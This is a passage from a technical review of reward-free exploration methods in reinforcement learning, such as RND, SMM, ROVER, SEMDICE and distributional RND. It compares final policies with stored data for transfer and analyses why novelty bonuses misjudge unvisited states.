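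On the pendulum, random actions produced the most even visits, with an entropy of 0.947 compared with 0.934 for SUN. But SUN covered more of the possible positions and speeds, 0.827 compared with 0.739. Each swing up to a rare position adds many visits to the common ones, which makes the visits less even. Random actions rarely reach those positions, so they mostly avoid this effect.

According to one figure caption in the paper, SUN outperforms all baselines in all environments, but the detailed results contradict this. Another method had the best score in four of the 26 combinations of environment and measure, though two of those differences were very small. The two clearer exceptions were the pendulum and AdaGoal's higher entropy in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

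### What SUN leaves open

SUN's visit counts, like other visit counts, carry little information when the agent sees images, because almost every image is unique. Yang and colleagues expect that no approximate count would solve this and suggest combining SUN's reachability term with a learned measure of novelty.

The agent can also choose only goals it has already seen. It discovers new states by accident, on the way to a goal or through random actions, which made up 10% of its steps in the gridworlds and standard control tasks. Unlike Go-Explore, it therefore doesn't fully separate returning from exploring, and it could still fail on a long route that allows no mistakes. The score also ignores the states along the way, so the agent doesn't prefer a route through many unfamiliar states to one through familiar states.

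Yang and colleagues did not compare SUN with RND or SMM. Their results show that SUN chooses goals better than the tested forms of AdaGoal and DISCOVER, but they do not show that choosing goals leads to better exploration than following a bonus or matching a target distribution.

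## Does exploration have to leave behind a policy, or only data?

Go-Explore's exploration phase leaves behind an archive of routes, and SMM leaves a collection of saved policies. RND's definition doesn't specify what to keep when reward-free training stops. A user can keep the final policy and let it explore again when a task arrives (policy transfer), or keep the replay buffer and learn the task from stored transitions (data transfer).

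The choice matters because Lee and colleagues' objection that RND does not converge applies only to the policy. A defender of novelty bonuses can accept the objection and still claim success if the buffer holds transitions from every room.

### Learning new tasks from stored data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't act in the environment during training. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, built a three-step procedure around this idea, which they call ExORL:

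1. An agent explores without a reward, usually for a million steps, and the program stores every transition.
2. For each new task, the program computes the reward that every stored transition would have earned. This step is relabelling.
3. An offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled data.

One reward-free dataset can serve several tasks. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, a single dataset was enough to nearly solve standing and walking and to make some progress on running. Yarats and colleagues also compared reward-free data with data from an agent trained with a reward for standing. Averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, scores were 106% higher with the reward-free data. In a further test, a dataset with only 25% reward-free transitions transferred to new tasks nearly as well as one with 100%.

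Yarats and colleagues compared nine ways of collecting data, including RND, SMM and random actions. On Walker, the best large datasets came from ICM, which uses the kind of prediction-error bonus that Lee and colleagues criticise. Training on only the later part of ICM's buffer gave worse results than training on all of it. This may be because the agent covers the environment over its whole history and not at the end, or because the later part is a smaller dataset.

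Wider exploration didn't always produce better data. On a reaching task for the Jaco robot arm, random actions beat all the exploration methods. Those methods had driven the arm outside its workspace, where it could earn little reward. Random actions kept the hand near its starting position.

*120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) uses no learned exploration policy, so exploration leaves behind only a dataset. An agent that must navigate to the place shown in a goal image collects data with random noise, then learns from it offline. The best results came from "pink" noise, which changes slowly enough to keep the agent moving in one direction for a while. One hour of data from pink noise with a uniform distribution led to about the same success rate as three hours from pink noise with a Gaussian distribution.

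### Tasks whose reward appears only on arrival

Relabelling works only if a program can compute the reward for a stored transition. It can for walking, because the stored state includes the robot's speed. But suppose a robot has explored a building with a camera and now has to find a gas leak with a new sensor. The stored images don't show where the leak is, so no program can relabel them. The robot has to go round the building again, and it will find the leak sooner if it already has a policy that reaches every room.

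In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) base their case for policy transfer on tasks with rare rewards. In many of these tasks, the agent learns that it has succeeded only when it reaches the goal.

Stored data also lose value when the environment changes. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) pretrains an agent for small grid worlds in which the rooms, objects, rules and goals vary. The agent may not know its goal at test time, so the policy takes the full history of observations, actions and rewards over several episodes as input, rather than a goal, and can adjust its search as it goes. In training, the program measures how hard a goal is by the agent's success in the last few episodes of a series, after the agent has had time to explore. The resulting policy adapted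 to new tasks better than an agent that learned from scratch. Old transitions would help less here, even if relabeled, because they describe rooms and rules that no longer apply.

A compromise is to keep only the network's learned representation of states and train a new policy on top of it. *Coverage as a Principle for Discovering Transferable Behavior in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues against this for hard exploration problems, because the agent goes back to collecting experience with a random policy and loses the long, structured behaviour it needs to find a reward.

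The buffer is still useful in the gas leak example. It contains transitions from every place the robot has visited, so a goal-conditioned policy trained on it could visit those places one by one. Once the robot has found the leak, the program can assign rewards to the stored states and compute an efficient route offline. An agent facing an unknown reward therefore needs an exploring policy at test time, but reward-free training doesn't have to produce that policy directly.

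### Computing an exploring policy from the buffer

The SEMDICE algorithm computes a policy with high state entropy from a buffer, without using any reward. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025) start from a flaw in earlier methods that maximise entropy with a replay buffer. These methods reward states that are rare in the buffer, which raises the buffer's entropy rather than the current policy's.

SEMDICE instead searches over possible occupancies, meaning the share of time a policy would spend on each state-action pair. It looks for the occupancy with the highest state entropy, but only among those that some policy could produce. For example, an agent can't spend time in a back room without also spending time in the corridor that leads there. A penalty keeps the solution close to the stored data. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local solution. In a small environment,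 the policy then picks each action in proportion to its share of the occupancy in that state.

Lee, Sun and Abbeel measured the entropy of the states visited by the current policy separately from that of the states in the buffer, in 100 runs on randomly generated environments with 20 states and four actions. Every method added ten episodes to its buffer per round, up to 1,000 episodes. One baseline received a reward of −log of each state's share of the buffer. Its buffer came close to maximum entropy, but its policy did not. The policy trained by their own method, SEMDICE, converged to the maximum, even when a random agent had collected all the data. A method that used only fresh data from its current policy could also reach the maximum, but it needed 100 times as many samples.

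The baseline's result supports the defence of novelty bonuses on a small scale, since an agent with a mediocre policy had an almost ideal buffer. SEMDICE brings the two sides closer because it can turn such a buffer into a policy that explores. But it can only use what the buffer contains, so if the agent never found a room, reweighting the stored transitions won't take it there.

Lee, Sun and Abbeel also measured the state entropy of policies on larger simulated robots. On Walker, RND's policy reached about the same entropy as SEMDICE's, although it took close to two million steps and SEMDICE took about 100,000. This result counts against the claim that RND never learns to explore. RND also did well on policy transfer in *URLB* (2021), a benchmark that fine-tunes pretrained policies on 12 robot tasks, with scores similar to those of ProtoRL, a leading entropy-based method. Methods that learn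 a set of distinct skills did much worse as a group. Yarats and colleagues place SMM in that group because their version of it trains four component policies, but the group's result doesn't show how SMM itself performed.

### ROVER: minimising the sum of squared shares

Pratticò and colleagues designed their method, ROVER, to produce a single policy that covers the environment. They ran it alongside RND and SMM and examined the policies and the buffers separately, which makes their experiment the most direct test so far of policy transfer against data transfer.

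For an environment with finitely many states, ROVER minimises the sum of the squared shares of time:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)^2$$

Here d_π is the discounted occupancy. J is also the probability that two visits, drawn independently at random from this distribution, fall in the same state. The objective doesn't mention a target distribution, but minimising it is equivalent to matching the uniform one. With N states, the squared distance from the uniform distribution is

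$$\sum_s\left(d_\pi(s)-\frac1N\right)^2=\sum_s d_\pi(s)^2-\frac2N\sum_s d_\pi(s)+\frac1N=J(\pi)-\frac1N$$

because the shares add up to one. The term 1/N doesn't depend on the policy, so the same policy minimises both quantities. The inverse, 1/J, is an effective number of states. For the four-state example, the values are:

| Share of time in A, B, C, D | J | Squared distance from uniform | Effective number of states |
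|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| one third each in A, B and C, none in D | 0.33 | 0.08 | 3 |

J ranks the three agents in the same order as state entropy does. Like SMM's divergence, it only mildly penalizes an agent that never visits D.

In larger environments, where states rarely recur, ROVER replaces "the same state" with "similar states". It sums d(x)·d(y)·k(x, y) over all pairs of states, where k measures their similarity, so time spent in two nearly identical places counts almost as if the agent had stayed in one. This leads to even coverage of the learned representation, but not necessarily of the environment. In its maze experiment, ROVER measured the similarity of images with a frozen random network, much like RND's target network.

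SMM estimates where its policies have been. ROVER predicts where a new policy would go, by repeating the following steps:

1. Collect transitions with the current policy and add them to the buffer.
2. Update the representation of states, and fit a model that predicts the next state's representation from the current state and action.
3. Start again from a uniformly random policy, and repeatedly adjust its action probabilities to lower J according to the model.
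4. Use the resulting policy to collect the next transitions.

To evaluate a candidate policy in step 3, ROVER uses a standard formula for the discounted occupancy:

$$d_\pi=(1-\gamma)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\nu_0$$

The vector ν₀ gives the distribution of starting states, and the matrix P_π gives the probability of moving from one state to another under policy π. The inverse adds up the probabilities of the agent being in each state after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on, with each step discounted. Unlike EVE, ROVER learns its transition model from data.

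### Why ROVER needs a sink state

The model is unreliable in places the agent has never been. It has no similar data there, so it predicts a next state of roughly zero, which adds nothing to J. Spending time in those places therefore appears to carry no penalty.

Suppose the data cover ten cells and the agent can divide its time among them freely. If it spends 10% of its time in each, J is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If it spends half its time outside these cells and divides the rest evenly among them, the model includes only the time inside, and J falls to 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. A policy that spends no time in the known cells has a J of zero, so it appears to be the best.

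Pratticò and colleagues therefore add an imaginary sink state to the model. Whatever part of a prediction the data don't support goes to the sink, which the agent can't leave. If m is the share of time the model assigns to the sink, the objective becomes

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)^2+\varepsilon^2m^2$$

The designer chooses ε, which sets the penalty for entering the unknown. The smaller ε is, the more time the best policy spends there. In the ten-cell example with ε = 1, it spends one eleventh of its time in the sink, as if the unknown were an eleventh cell. With ε² = 0.1, it spends half its time there, as if the unknown were ten more cells.

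To test whether the sink mattered, Pratticò and colleagues fitted the model only to the most recent batch of data in an environment with several rooms. Without the sink, rooms missing from the latest batch became unknown again, and the policy oscillated over the first few rooms. With the sink, the policy expanded into new rooms and still visited the old ones. They expect a normal replay buffer to make the oscillation less abrupt but not to prevent it. ROVER's objective alone therefore does not prevent the cycling that Lee and colleagues found in SMM without historical averaging.

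### What the gridworlds showed

The main diagnostic environment, Middle Room, has 129 cells. The agent starts in a central room connected to the surrounding rooms by one-cell-wide corridors. Each episode lasts 15 steps, which leaves little time to visit more than one outer room, so a policy must take different corridors in different episodes to cover the environment.

Pratticò and colleagues drew 50 trajectories from one saved policy per method. ROVER's policy spread over the rooms. The other methods, including RND and SMM, had visited different regions during training, but their saved policies often concentrated on one region. The evidence is maps of visited cells, with no numerical score, and each method's map comes from a single "representative" checkpoint. Further maps from four points in training show the same pattern.

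Multi-Rooms has 109 cells in five rooms along a corridor, with episodes of 300 steps. All the baselines explored every room during training, but their final policies couldn't be relied on to reach them all, so the defenders of novelty bonuses and their critics were both right about this environment. ROVER reached full coverage in fewer steps than the baselines, and its final policy could cover the environment again in about a tenth of the steps the first exploration took.

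In a simpler environment with two rooms, Pratticò and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained policies to reach a goal, using DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent learned faster starting from ROVER's policy than from RND's, SMM's or an untrained one. The advantage depends on how rare the reward is. In Multi-Rooms, when the agent observed its exact cell and was rewarded for getting closer to the goal, starting from ROVER's policy was not significantly better than starting from scratch.

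### Final policies in U-Maze

U-Maze is the only environment outside the gridworlds where the final policies are compared numerically on coverage. The agent has four actions for pushing a ball through a U-shaped maze, and it observes either the ball's position and speed or a stack of four images. Each method trained for 250,000 steps from each of three starting positions, with three random seeds per position. For each of the nine runs, Pratticò and colleagues froze the final policy, drew three sets of 50 trajectories and averaged the percentage of cells that each set visited.

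The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the nine runs. APT rewards states that are far from their nearest neighbours in the data, and CIC trains a set of distinct skills. MAXENT is the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues.

| Method | Coverage from position and speed | Coverage from images |
|---|---|---|
| ROVER | 83.2% ± 4.6 | 81.3% ± 6.3 |
| CIC | 82.0% ± 7.2 | 20.5% ± 10.6 |
| Random actions | 75.9% ± 12.2 | 75.9% ± 12.2 |
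| APT | 65.3% ± 11.8 | 65.0% ± 27.8 |
| SMM | 60.1% ± 18.9 | 25.2% ± 14.4 |
| RND | 47.7% ± 18.1 | 23.6% ± 12.3 |
| MAXENT | 19.9% ± 12.1 | 17.5% ± 11.7 |

SMM's average is 12.4 percentage points above RND's when the agent observes position and speed, but results vary too much between runs to tell whether the methods differ. With nine runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −6 to +31 points. When the agent observes images, the averages differ by only 1.7 points, and the interval is about −12 to +15. Coverage varied by 12 points even for a random policy, which learns nothing. Some of the spread comes from the three starting positions, so comparing the methods at each position could be more precise, but the published figures pool them.

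RND's final policy covered 28 points less than random actions when given position and speed, and 52 points less when given images, which is far more than chance would explain. SMM's shortfall is just as clear with images but borderline with position and speed. In this maze, reward-free training therefore left RND with a final policy that explored worse than random actions, as Lee and colleagues' argument would predict. The same was true of SMM, at least with images, although their theory was meant to fix this problem.

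ROVER's lead is less secure when it learns from position and speed than when it learns from images. With position and speed, it covers only seven points more than random actions, a gap that could be due to chance over nine runs, and it is about level with CIC. U-Maze is also an easy environment if random actions cover three quarters of it. ROVER's clearest advantage is its consistency across the two kinds of input, since no other learned method covered more than 65% from images.

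### Learning offline from the same kind of buffer

Pratticò and colleagues then ran the kind of test that defenders of data transfer use. As in ExORL, they collected a fixed dataset with each method, added a reward and trained a policy offline. Their main offline algorithm was CQL (conservative Q-learning), which lowers its value estimates for actions that the data don't support. This matters because an offline agent can't try an action to find out that its estimate was too high.

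The agent received −1 per step until it reached the goal, so returns closer to zero are better. A return of −80 in Two Rooms or −300 in Multi-Rooms means that it never arrived. Every dataset was good enough for a goal in the first room of Two Rooms. The results for the other goals were as follows:

| Source of the data | Two Rooms, room 2 | Multi-Rooms, room 2 | Multi-Rooms, room 4 | Multi-Rooms, room 5 |
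|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −35 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| SMM | −80 | −300 | −300 | −300 |
| RND | −80 | −11 | −300 | −300 |
| APT | −80 | −11 | −300 | −300 |
| CIC | −17 | −11 | −21 | −300 |
| ROVER | −17 | −11 | −21 | −26 |

RND's data was enough to solve the Room 2 goal of Multi-Rooms, but SMM's was not, and both failed on the farther goals. In Two Rooms, both did worse than random actions, which averaged −35. Five successes and two failures in seven runs would give that average.

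RND's advantage over SMM on that one goal was the same for all seven random seeds. But Pratticò and colleagues describe one fixed dataset per method, so each method's seven agents may all have learned from the same data. In that case, the lack of variation across seeds shows only that CQL is consistent, and another training run of RND or SMM could have produced a better or worse dataset. With DDPG in place of CQL, RND averaged −217 on the same goal, which corresponds to two successes in seven, while SMM again had none.

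The failures weaken the case for the buffer. Several methods had covered comparable parts of the environment, including the distant rooms, yet the offline learner couldn't use their data. Pratticò and colleagues attribute this to how the visits were distributed, because an offline agent needs well-documented sequences of transitions all the way from the start to the goal. ROVER's buffer contained many visits near the start and in the corridors, because its policy kept passing through them. CIC's visits were spread more evenly. The more even spread seemed to suit DDPG better on the most distant goal, where CIC's average corresponds to four successes in seven and ROVER's to two, but that difference could easily be chance.

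A simpler explanation for some of the failures is too little training. CQL trained for only 15,000 updates in this test, while Yarats and colleagues trained their offline agents for 500,000. When the only reward is at the goal, value estimates have to spread back step by step along a long route, which takes many updates. With longer training, CQL might have learned to reach the farther goals from RND's or SMM's data. We also can't infer much from these failures about the Walker results in ExORL, where the reward was available at almost every step.

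### Was the comparison fair to SMM and RND?

Pratticò and colleagues say they "engineered these environments from scratch" to isolate the layouts that make other methods oscillate. This is a reasonable way to demonstrate a failure and find its cause, but it doesn't show how common the failure is. On Walker, which wasn't built for this purpose, RND ended up with a high-entropy policy. U-Maze is an existing environment, so its results are stronger evidence here.

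A larger problem is that the experiments score one checkpoint, whereas SMM outputs a mixture of past policies. With fifty evaluation episodes, such a mixture would have many chances to visit different rooms. The paper's appendix says that the skill-based methods draw a random skill for each trajectory, but neither the appendix nor the main text mentions drawing from SMM's past policies. MAXENT, which in theory also needs a mixture, had the lowest coverage in U-Maze, which is consistent with these methods scoring worse when only one checkpoint is tested.

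SMM may have had a partial substitute. According to the appendix, the ROVER experiments follow the codebase of *URLB*, and the SMM version from that codebase trained four component policies in ExORL. If the ROVER experiments used the same settings and drew a component at random, the trajectories came from four policies instead of one. But all four would come from the same moment in training, so they could all have stopped visiting the same rooms.

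The U-Maze score also fits ROVER's objective more closely than the baselines' objectives. The score counts positions, and ROVER maximised coverage of positions, ignoring speed. The paper describes no such adjustment for the baselines. An RND agent that receives both position and speed also earns a bonus for moving through a familiar cell at an unfamiliar speed. SMM could have used a target distribution over positions alone, much as Lee and colleagues based their target for the robot hand on the knob's angle.

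Still, scoring a single policy is fair if the user needs a single policy. Fine-tuning starts from one network, and there is no obvious way to start it from a hundred. A mixture can collect data for a new agent, but that agent's own policy then has to learn the task from the beginning. The experiments show that the last policy from RND or SMM can explore poorly, even after training that covered everything, but not that SMM fails when its policies are mixed as the method prescribes, or that RND would fail if its policies were mixed too.

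ROVER has to invert a matrix that grows with the amount of data, so it uses only a sample of the buffer. Pratticò and colleagues have tested it only in small environments with four discrete actions, and they don't claim that it already scales.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train RND, SMM and ROVER in the same environments for the same number of steps, with the same choice of which features to cover. It would save policies throughout training as well as the full buffer. Each run would then yield four things to compare:

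- the final policy;
- a mixture of the saved policies, with a new one for each episode;
- an exploring policy that SEMDICE computes from the buffer;
- the buffer itself, for offline learning.

The environments should include some that were not designed to expose oscillation. For tasks whose reward a program can compute afterwards, the researchers would relabel the buffer with that reward and measure how well an offline agent performs after long training. For tasks whose reward appears only when the agent reaches a goal, they would hide the goal and count the steps each exploring policy needs to find it. The count would have to include the steps any new agent spends learning, because otherwise a mixture would appear to need fewer steps than it does.

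Nine runs per method would be too few. If the true difference between SMM and RND in U-Maze were 12 points, with the spreads reported there, an experiment would need about 35 training runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Each run would also need its own buffer, so that the offline results reflect differences between exploration methods and not chance variation in a single dataset.

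If the mixture of RND's saved policies found hidden goals as quickly as ROVER's single policy, saving checkpoints would be enough to answer the objection that RND doesn't converge. If the mixture did badly but the policy SEMDICE computed from RND's buffer did well, the data would be enough, even when nobody can relabel it with the reward in advance. Exploration would have to train a covering policy from the start only if both failed where ROVER succeeded.

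## Does the bonus stay high where visits are few?

Whether an agent produces a policy or a dataset, it can only cover states that something draws it to. RND uses a prediction error for this, and SMM uses a density model. Both signals are neural network outputs rather than true visit counts, so they can inaccurately reflect how familiar a state is.

A bonus that is too low is less likely to be corrected than one that is too high. When the bonus is too high in a familiar state, the agent goes there and the network trains on more examples, which usually lowers the bonus unless noise keeps it up. But the agent has no reason to go to an unvisited state where the bonus is too low, so the network never gets the data that would correct the error.

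### How RND's error can vanish in an unvisited state

RND works if the predictor matches the target only near states it has trained on. In a small enough example, one can see by hand how this fails. Suppose two numbers describe each state, and the target network is linear, with random weights 2 and −1:

$$f(x)=2x_1-x_2$$

The predictor is linear too. The agent visits (1,0), where the target's output is 2, and (0,1), where it is −1. To match both outputs, the predictor must learn the weights 2 and −1, which makes it an exact copy of the target. At (1,1), which the agent has never visited, both networks output 1, so the bonus is zero.

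If the first number means "holding the key" and the second means "standing at the door", this agent has held the key and stood at the door, but never both at once. It gets no bonus for bringing the key to the door.

Ordinary networks aren't linear, and a few observations don't determine all their weights. But they also generalise from one state to another, and they can do this too much, which Jeong, Lee and colleagues call overgeneralisation in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026). They trained an ordinary RND predictor on points from a circle. The error was high in some areas outside the circle but low in the empty hole in the middle, where its values overlapped with those on the circle itself. An agent following this bonus would have a reason to move outwards but little reason to explore the hole.

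### Uneven bonuses before and after training

RND's bonus can also differ between states that are equally familiar. Before training, the agent hasn't visited any states, so they should all have the same bonus. But the bonus is the squared difference between the outputs of two random networks, which varies with the state. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) derives the expected bonus for linear networks. If all weights are independent with variance σ², the expected bonus at x is 2σ²‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The state (3,4) therefore starts with 25 times the expected bonus of (1,0).

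After long training, it is also hard to tell from the predictor's error whether the agent has visited a state 50 times or 5,000, because each state has one correct output and the predictor has already learned it. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tracked the RND bonus for five observations from a replay buffer as the number of visits rose. At the same number of visits, the five bonuses clearly differed.

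Yang, Tao and colleagues call both problems "bonus inconsistency". Their remedy, distributional RND (DRND), uses N fixed random targets instead of one. Each time the agent visits a state, the program picks one of the targets at random and trains the predictor on its output. The predictor can't match all the targets at once, so the best it can do after n visits is to output the average of the n answers it has seen. This average settles towards the mean of all the targets as n grows, and its remaining distance from the mean therefore contains information about n. DRND estimates 1/n as

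$$y=\frac{f^2-\mu^2}{v}$$

where f is the predictor's output for the state, μ the mean of the targets' outputs and v their variance.

Suppose there are two targets, which output 0 and 2 for some state, so μ and v are both 1. After one visit the predictor has learned either 0 or 2, which makes y either −1 or 3, with an average of 1. After four visits the average of y is 1/4, and after 100 it is 1/100. A single estimate can be far off, especially when n is small, and DRND's count term is the square root of y, which isn't defined when y is negative. The full bonus adds the squared distance between the predictor and μ, which is more reliable for states with few visits.

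To test this, Yang, Tao and colleagues drew 100 random datasets and used the KL divergence to measure how far the bonuses were from the ideal.

| Comparison | RND | DRND |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with equal bonuses everywhere | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| After training, with 1/√n | 0.095 | 0.048 |

DRND came closer to the ideal both times, but the paper's linear analysis doesn't explain the improvement before training. With N targets, the factor of 2 in the expected bonus becomes 1 + 1/N, so ten targets reduce it to 1.1. That shrinks the difference between the bonuses at (3,4) and (1,0), but the first is still 25 times the second. The KL divergence compares each state's share of the total bonus, and multiplying every bonus by the same factor doesn't change those shares.

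In random distribution distillation (RDD), Fang and colleagues replace the finite set of targets with a normal distribution. One fixed random network gives a mean μ(s) for each state, and fresh noise with variance σ² is added every time the predictor trains. The bonus is the squared distance between the predictor and μ(s), averaged over the network's outputs, so unlike DRND's estimate it can never be negative. With no noise, RDD becomes ordinary RND. If the predictor learns the exact average of its n noisy targets, the expected bonus is σ²/n, which falls faster than the 1/√n supported by the older theory of rewarded tasks.

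### Why counting noise doesn't cure overgeneralisation

The calculations behind DRND and RDD assume that the predictor stores a separate average for each state, but a neural network uses the same weights for all states. Fang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their assumption that targets for different states are independent, since a network may produce similar targets for similar states.

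In the linear example, both methods can estimate many visits to a state the agent has never visited. Suppose the agent has visited (1,0) and (0,1) 100 times each and (1,1) never. With DRND and many linear targets, the predictor's output at (1,1) is the sum of its two learned averages. The expected squared error and the variance of the targets are both twice as large at (1,1) as at either visited state, so their ratio is still about 1/100 and DRND's estimate for (1,1) is about 100 visits. With RDD and a linear mean, the error doubles but the noise variance stays the same, so the estimate is about 50 visits.

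Fang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the RDD bonus, consisting of a term that falls with the number of visits and a term for imperfect training. This limit keeps the bonus from staying too high in familiar states, but a bonus of zero in an unfamiliar state would also satisfy it.

In one test of DRND, Yang, Tao and colleagues built a dataset of 100 categories in which category 1 appears once, category 2 twice and so on. They gave each category its own input, with a single 1 and 99 zeros. DRND's bonuses followed the number of appearances more closely than RND's did. But these inputs are all equally different from one another, so the predictor has little opportunity to overgeneralise. The same was true of the deep sea grid used by Diaz-Bone and colleagues.

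Jeong and colleagues mapped DRND's bonus on two-dimensional data. It separated well-spaced clusters better than RND's bonus did, but it did not reliably pick out the gap in a ring or the space between the arms of a spiral. They judged the maps by eye, and DRND competes with their own method, but the result is what one would expect from the linear example.

### The part played by the random target

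Jeong and colleagues argue that RND overgeneralises because of how the target and predictor fit together. They model the predictor as an infinitely wide network and the target as a random function in which k(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs at two states. With many outputs, the RND error at a state x then approaches

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-2A_x\,k(X,x)+A_x\,k(X,X)\,A_x^{\top}$$

Here X is the set of visited states, and A_x contains the coefficients by which the predictor multiplies the target's outputs at those states before adding them to form its guess for x. In the linear example, the guess for (1,1) is the sum of the two known outputs, so both coefficients are 1. If the target's weights have variance 1, the three terms are 2, −4 and 2, so the error is zero.

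The bonus returns if we keep the linear predictor but use a target whose outputs at separate places are nearly unrelated. If the target's covariance is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2α²) with α = 0.5, its outputs at states one unit apart have a correlation of only 0.14. The predictor can still match the target at (1,0) and (0,1), and it still predicts the sum of those two outputs at (1,1), but the expected squared error there is now about 2.5 because the target's output generally differs from that sum.

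An ordinary target doesn't do this often enough, according to Jeong and colleagues, because it usually has the same architecture as the predictor. They split the target's outputs on the training states into patterns, from smooth ones that the predictor learns easily to irregular ones that it learns poorly. The error that remains in pattern i is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\right)^2 q_i$$

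where λᵢ measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, qᵢ is the amount of variation the target has in it, and λ is the strength of a penalty on the predictor's fit. With λ = 0.1, an easy pattern with λᵢ = 10 keeps only 0.01% of its variation as error, and a hard one with λᵢ = 0.01 keeps 83%. A random network has most of its variation in the easy patterns, so little error survives.

This second formula describes errors on states the agent has visited, so it doesn't prove that the error collapses in an unvisited hole. It also includes a penalty, weighted by λ, that ordinary RND doesn't have, and as λ approaches zero, the errors on visited states disappear for any target. The formula for σ²(x) does apply to unvisited states, and together with the maps it is better evidence of a collapse there.

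The proposed repair, RFF-RND, replaces the target network with random Fourier features, which are cosine waves with random frequencies and phases:

$$f_j(x)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

The designer sets the bandwidth α, the typical distance over which the waves change. On two-dimensional test data, RFF-RND separated the data from the gaps more clearly than RND did. If α was too small, the bonus became noisy, and if α was too large, the bonus in the gaps became low again. In robot-arm tasks, agents with α = 2 took 76% longer to reach a 50% success rate than agents with α = 1.

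A small bandwidth also makes the noisy-TV problem worse. Suppose an observation contains ten numbers of pure noise, each with standard deviation 1. With a bandwidth of α = 1, a formula in the paper gives two observations of the same underlying state an average similarity of 0.004, so the agent could mistake every visit for a new state. With α = 5 the similarity is 0.68, but the target may blur real differences between states. Jeong and colleagues suggest separate bandwidths for the noise and for the features that matter, but this requires knowing which parts of the observation are noise.

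They report that the correlation between the measured error and the error their theory predicts was 0.65 with four outputs, about 0.97 with 64 and 0.993 with 256. These figures don't compare the error with visit counts. The other results are task scores. On Montezuma's Revenge, where agents also received the game's score, RFF-RND kept improving after RND and DRND had levelled off. In offline learning, where the error serves as a penalty on actions that the data don't support, RFF-RND averaged 87.8 over 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 85.9 for DRND and 82.5 for RND. The researchers tuned the bandwidth and the penalty separately for each dataset and took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. None of these experiments measures the coverage of an agent that explores without a task reward.

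### What the link to deep ensembles guarantees

Another theoretical result is more favourable to RND. A deep ensemble is a set of networks that train on the same data from different random starting weights. Where their predictions differ, the data do not determine the answer, which is why many researchers use the variance between predictions to measure uncertainty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that half of RND's expected squared error equals this variance. An RND model with K outputs behaves like an ensemble of K + 1 networks but requires much less computation.

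The proof requires infinitely wide networks, training that runs to convergence, independent Gaussian starting weights, and the same architecture for the target, the predictor and the ensemble members. In a numerical check with small networks and ten training points, the difference between the two quantities shrank sharply as the networks got wider. Zanger and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for networks of finite width, which learn new features during training.

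The link to Bayesian inference is narrower, because making the error behave like a draw from an exact Bayesian posterior required a special target built from the predictor's own gradients at its starting weights. Standard RND doesn't use such a target.

The equivalence is consistent with the finding that RND overgeneralises. Zanger and colleagues arrive at essentially the same formula as Jeong and colleagues, except that theirs also includes the random function that the predictor computes before training. The members of an ensemble of linear networks trained on (1,0) and (0,1) would also agree at (1,1), and rightly, because these two observations determine a linear function of two variables. But the agent needs to know whether it has seen what happens when it brings the key to the door, and it can't tell that from certainty about a random linear function.

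The equivalence also doesn't make the bonus a visit count. Under its assumptions, the error is zero at every training state, whether the agent has been there once or a thousand times. In practice, RND's error falls gradually with repeated visits because training is incomplete, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

### When SMM's density model misjudges a rare state

SMM's pseudo-reward for a uniform target is −log q(s) plus a constant, where q is the density model's estimate. If a common state gets 10% of the visits and a rare one gets 0.01%, then with an accurate model −log q is 2.3 nats in the common state and 9.2 in the rare one. The table shows what happens when the model is wrong about the rare state.

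| Model's estimate for the rare state | −log q in the rare state | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (correct) | 9.2 | Strongly prefers the rare state |
| 1% | 4.6 | Prefers it less |
| 20% | 1.6 | Prefers the common state |
| 0.000001% | 18.4 | Overvalues the rare state until the model corrects itself |

If the density estimate is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the reward changes by 4.6 nats. If the estimate is too low, the agent visits the state often, and the new data soon corrects the estimate. If it is too high, the agent avoids the state and the model gets little new data about it. Historical averaging doesn't solve this, because it can't supply data from a state that no earlier policy visited.

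Errors in the model can also distort the agent's objective, because they add the divergence between the state marginal and the model to the state entropy. The agent can increase this divergence by visiting states that the model fits badly, which may just be hard to model.

The risk is greater with the variational autoencoder that Lee and colleagues used, because they estimated log q from its reconstruction error. A plain, unfamiliar corridor may be easier to reconstruct than a detailed room, however often the agent has visited the room. The corridor would then wrongly get the higher estimate of log q. The autoencoder can also overgeneralise, as RND does. A linear autoencoder with two hidden units that has learned to reconstruct (1,0) and (0,1) also reconstructs (1,1) perfectly. A variational autoencoder adds noise and a regularising term, so it won't do exactly this, but its reconstruction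 error still depends on how the network generalises.

Lee and colleagues computed the densities exactly in their gridworld experiments, so this problem couldn't arise there. In their robot-arm experiments the density model was a source of error, but they measured the resulting coverage and task success, not how closely the model's estimates matched the actual visits.

### Measuring distances instead of fitting a density

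One way to avoid fitting a density model is to look at how far a state is from the nearest stored states. If the distance to the k-th nearest of N stored states is r_k in a space with d dimensions, the density is roughly k divided by N times the volume of a ball with that radius. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log\hat q(s)\approx d\log r_k(s)+\text{constant}$$

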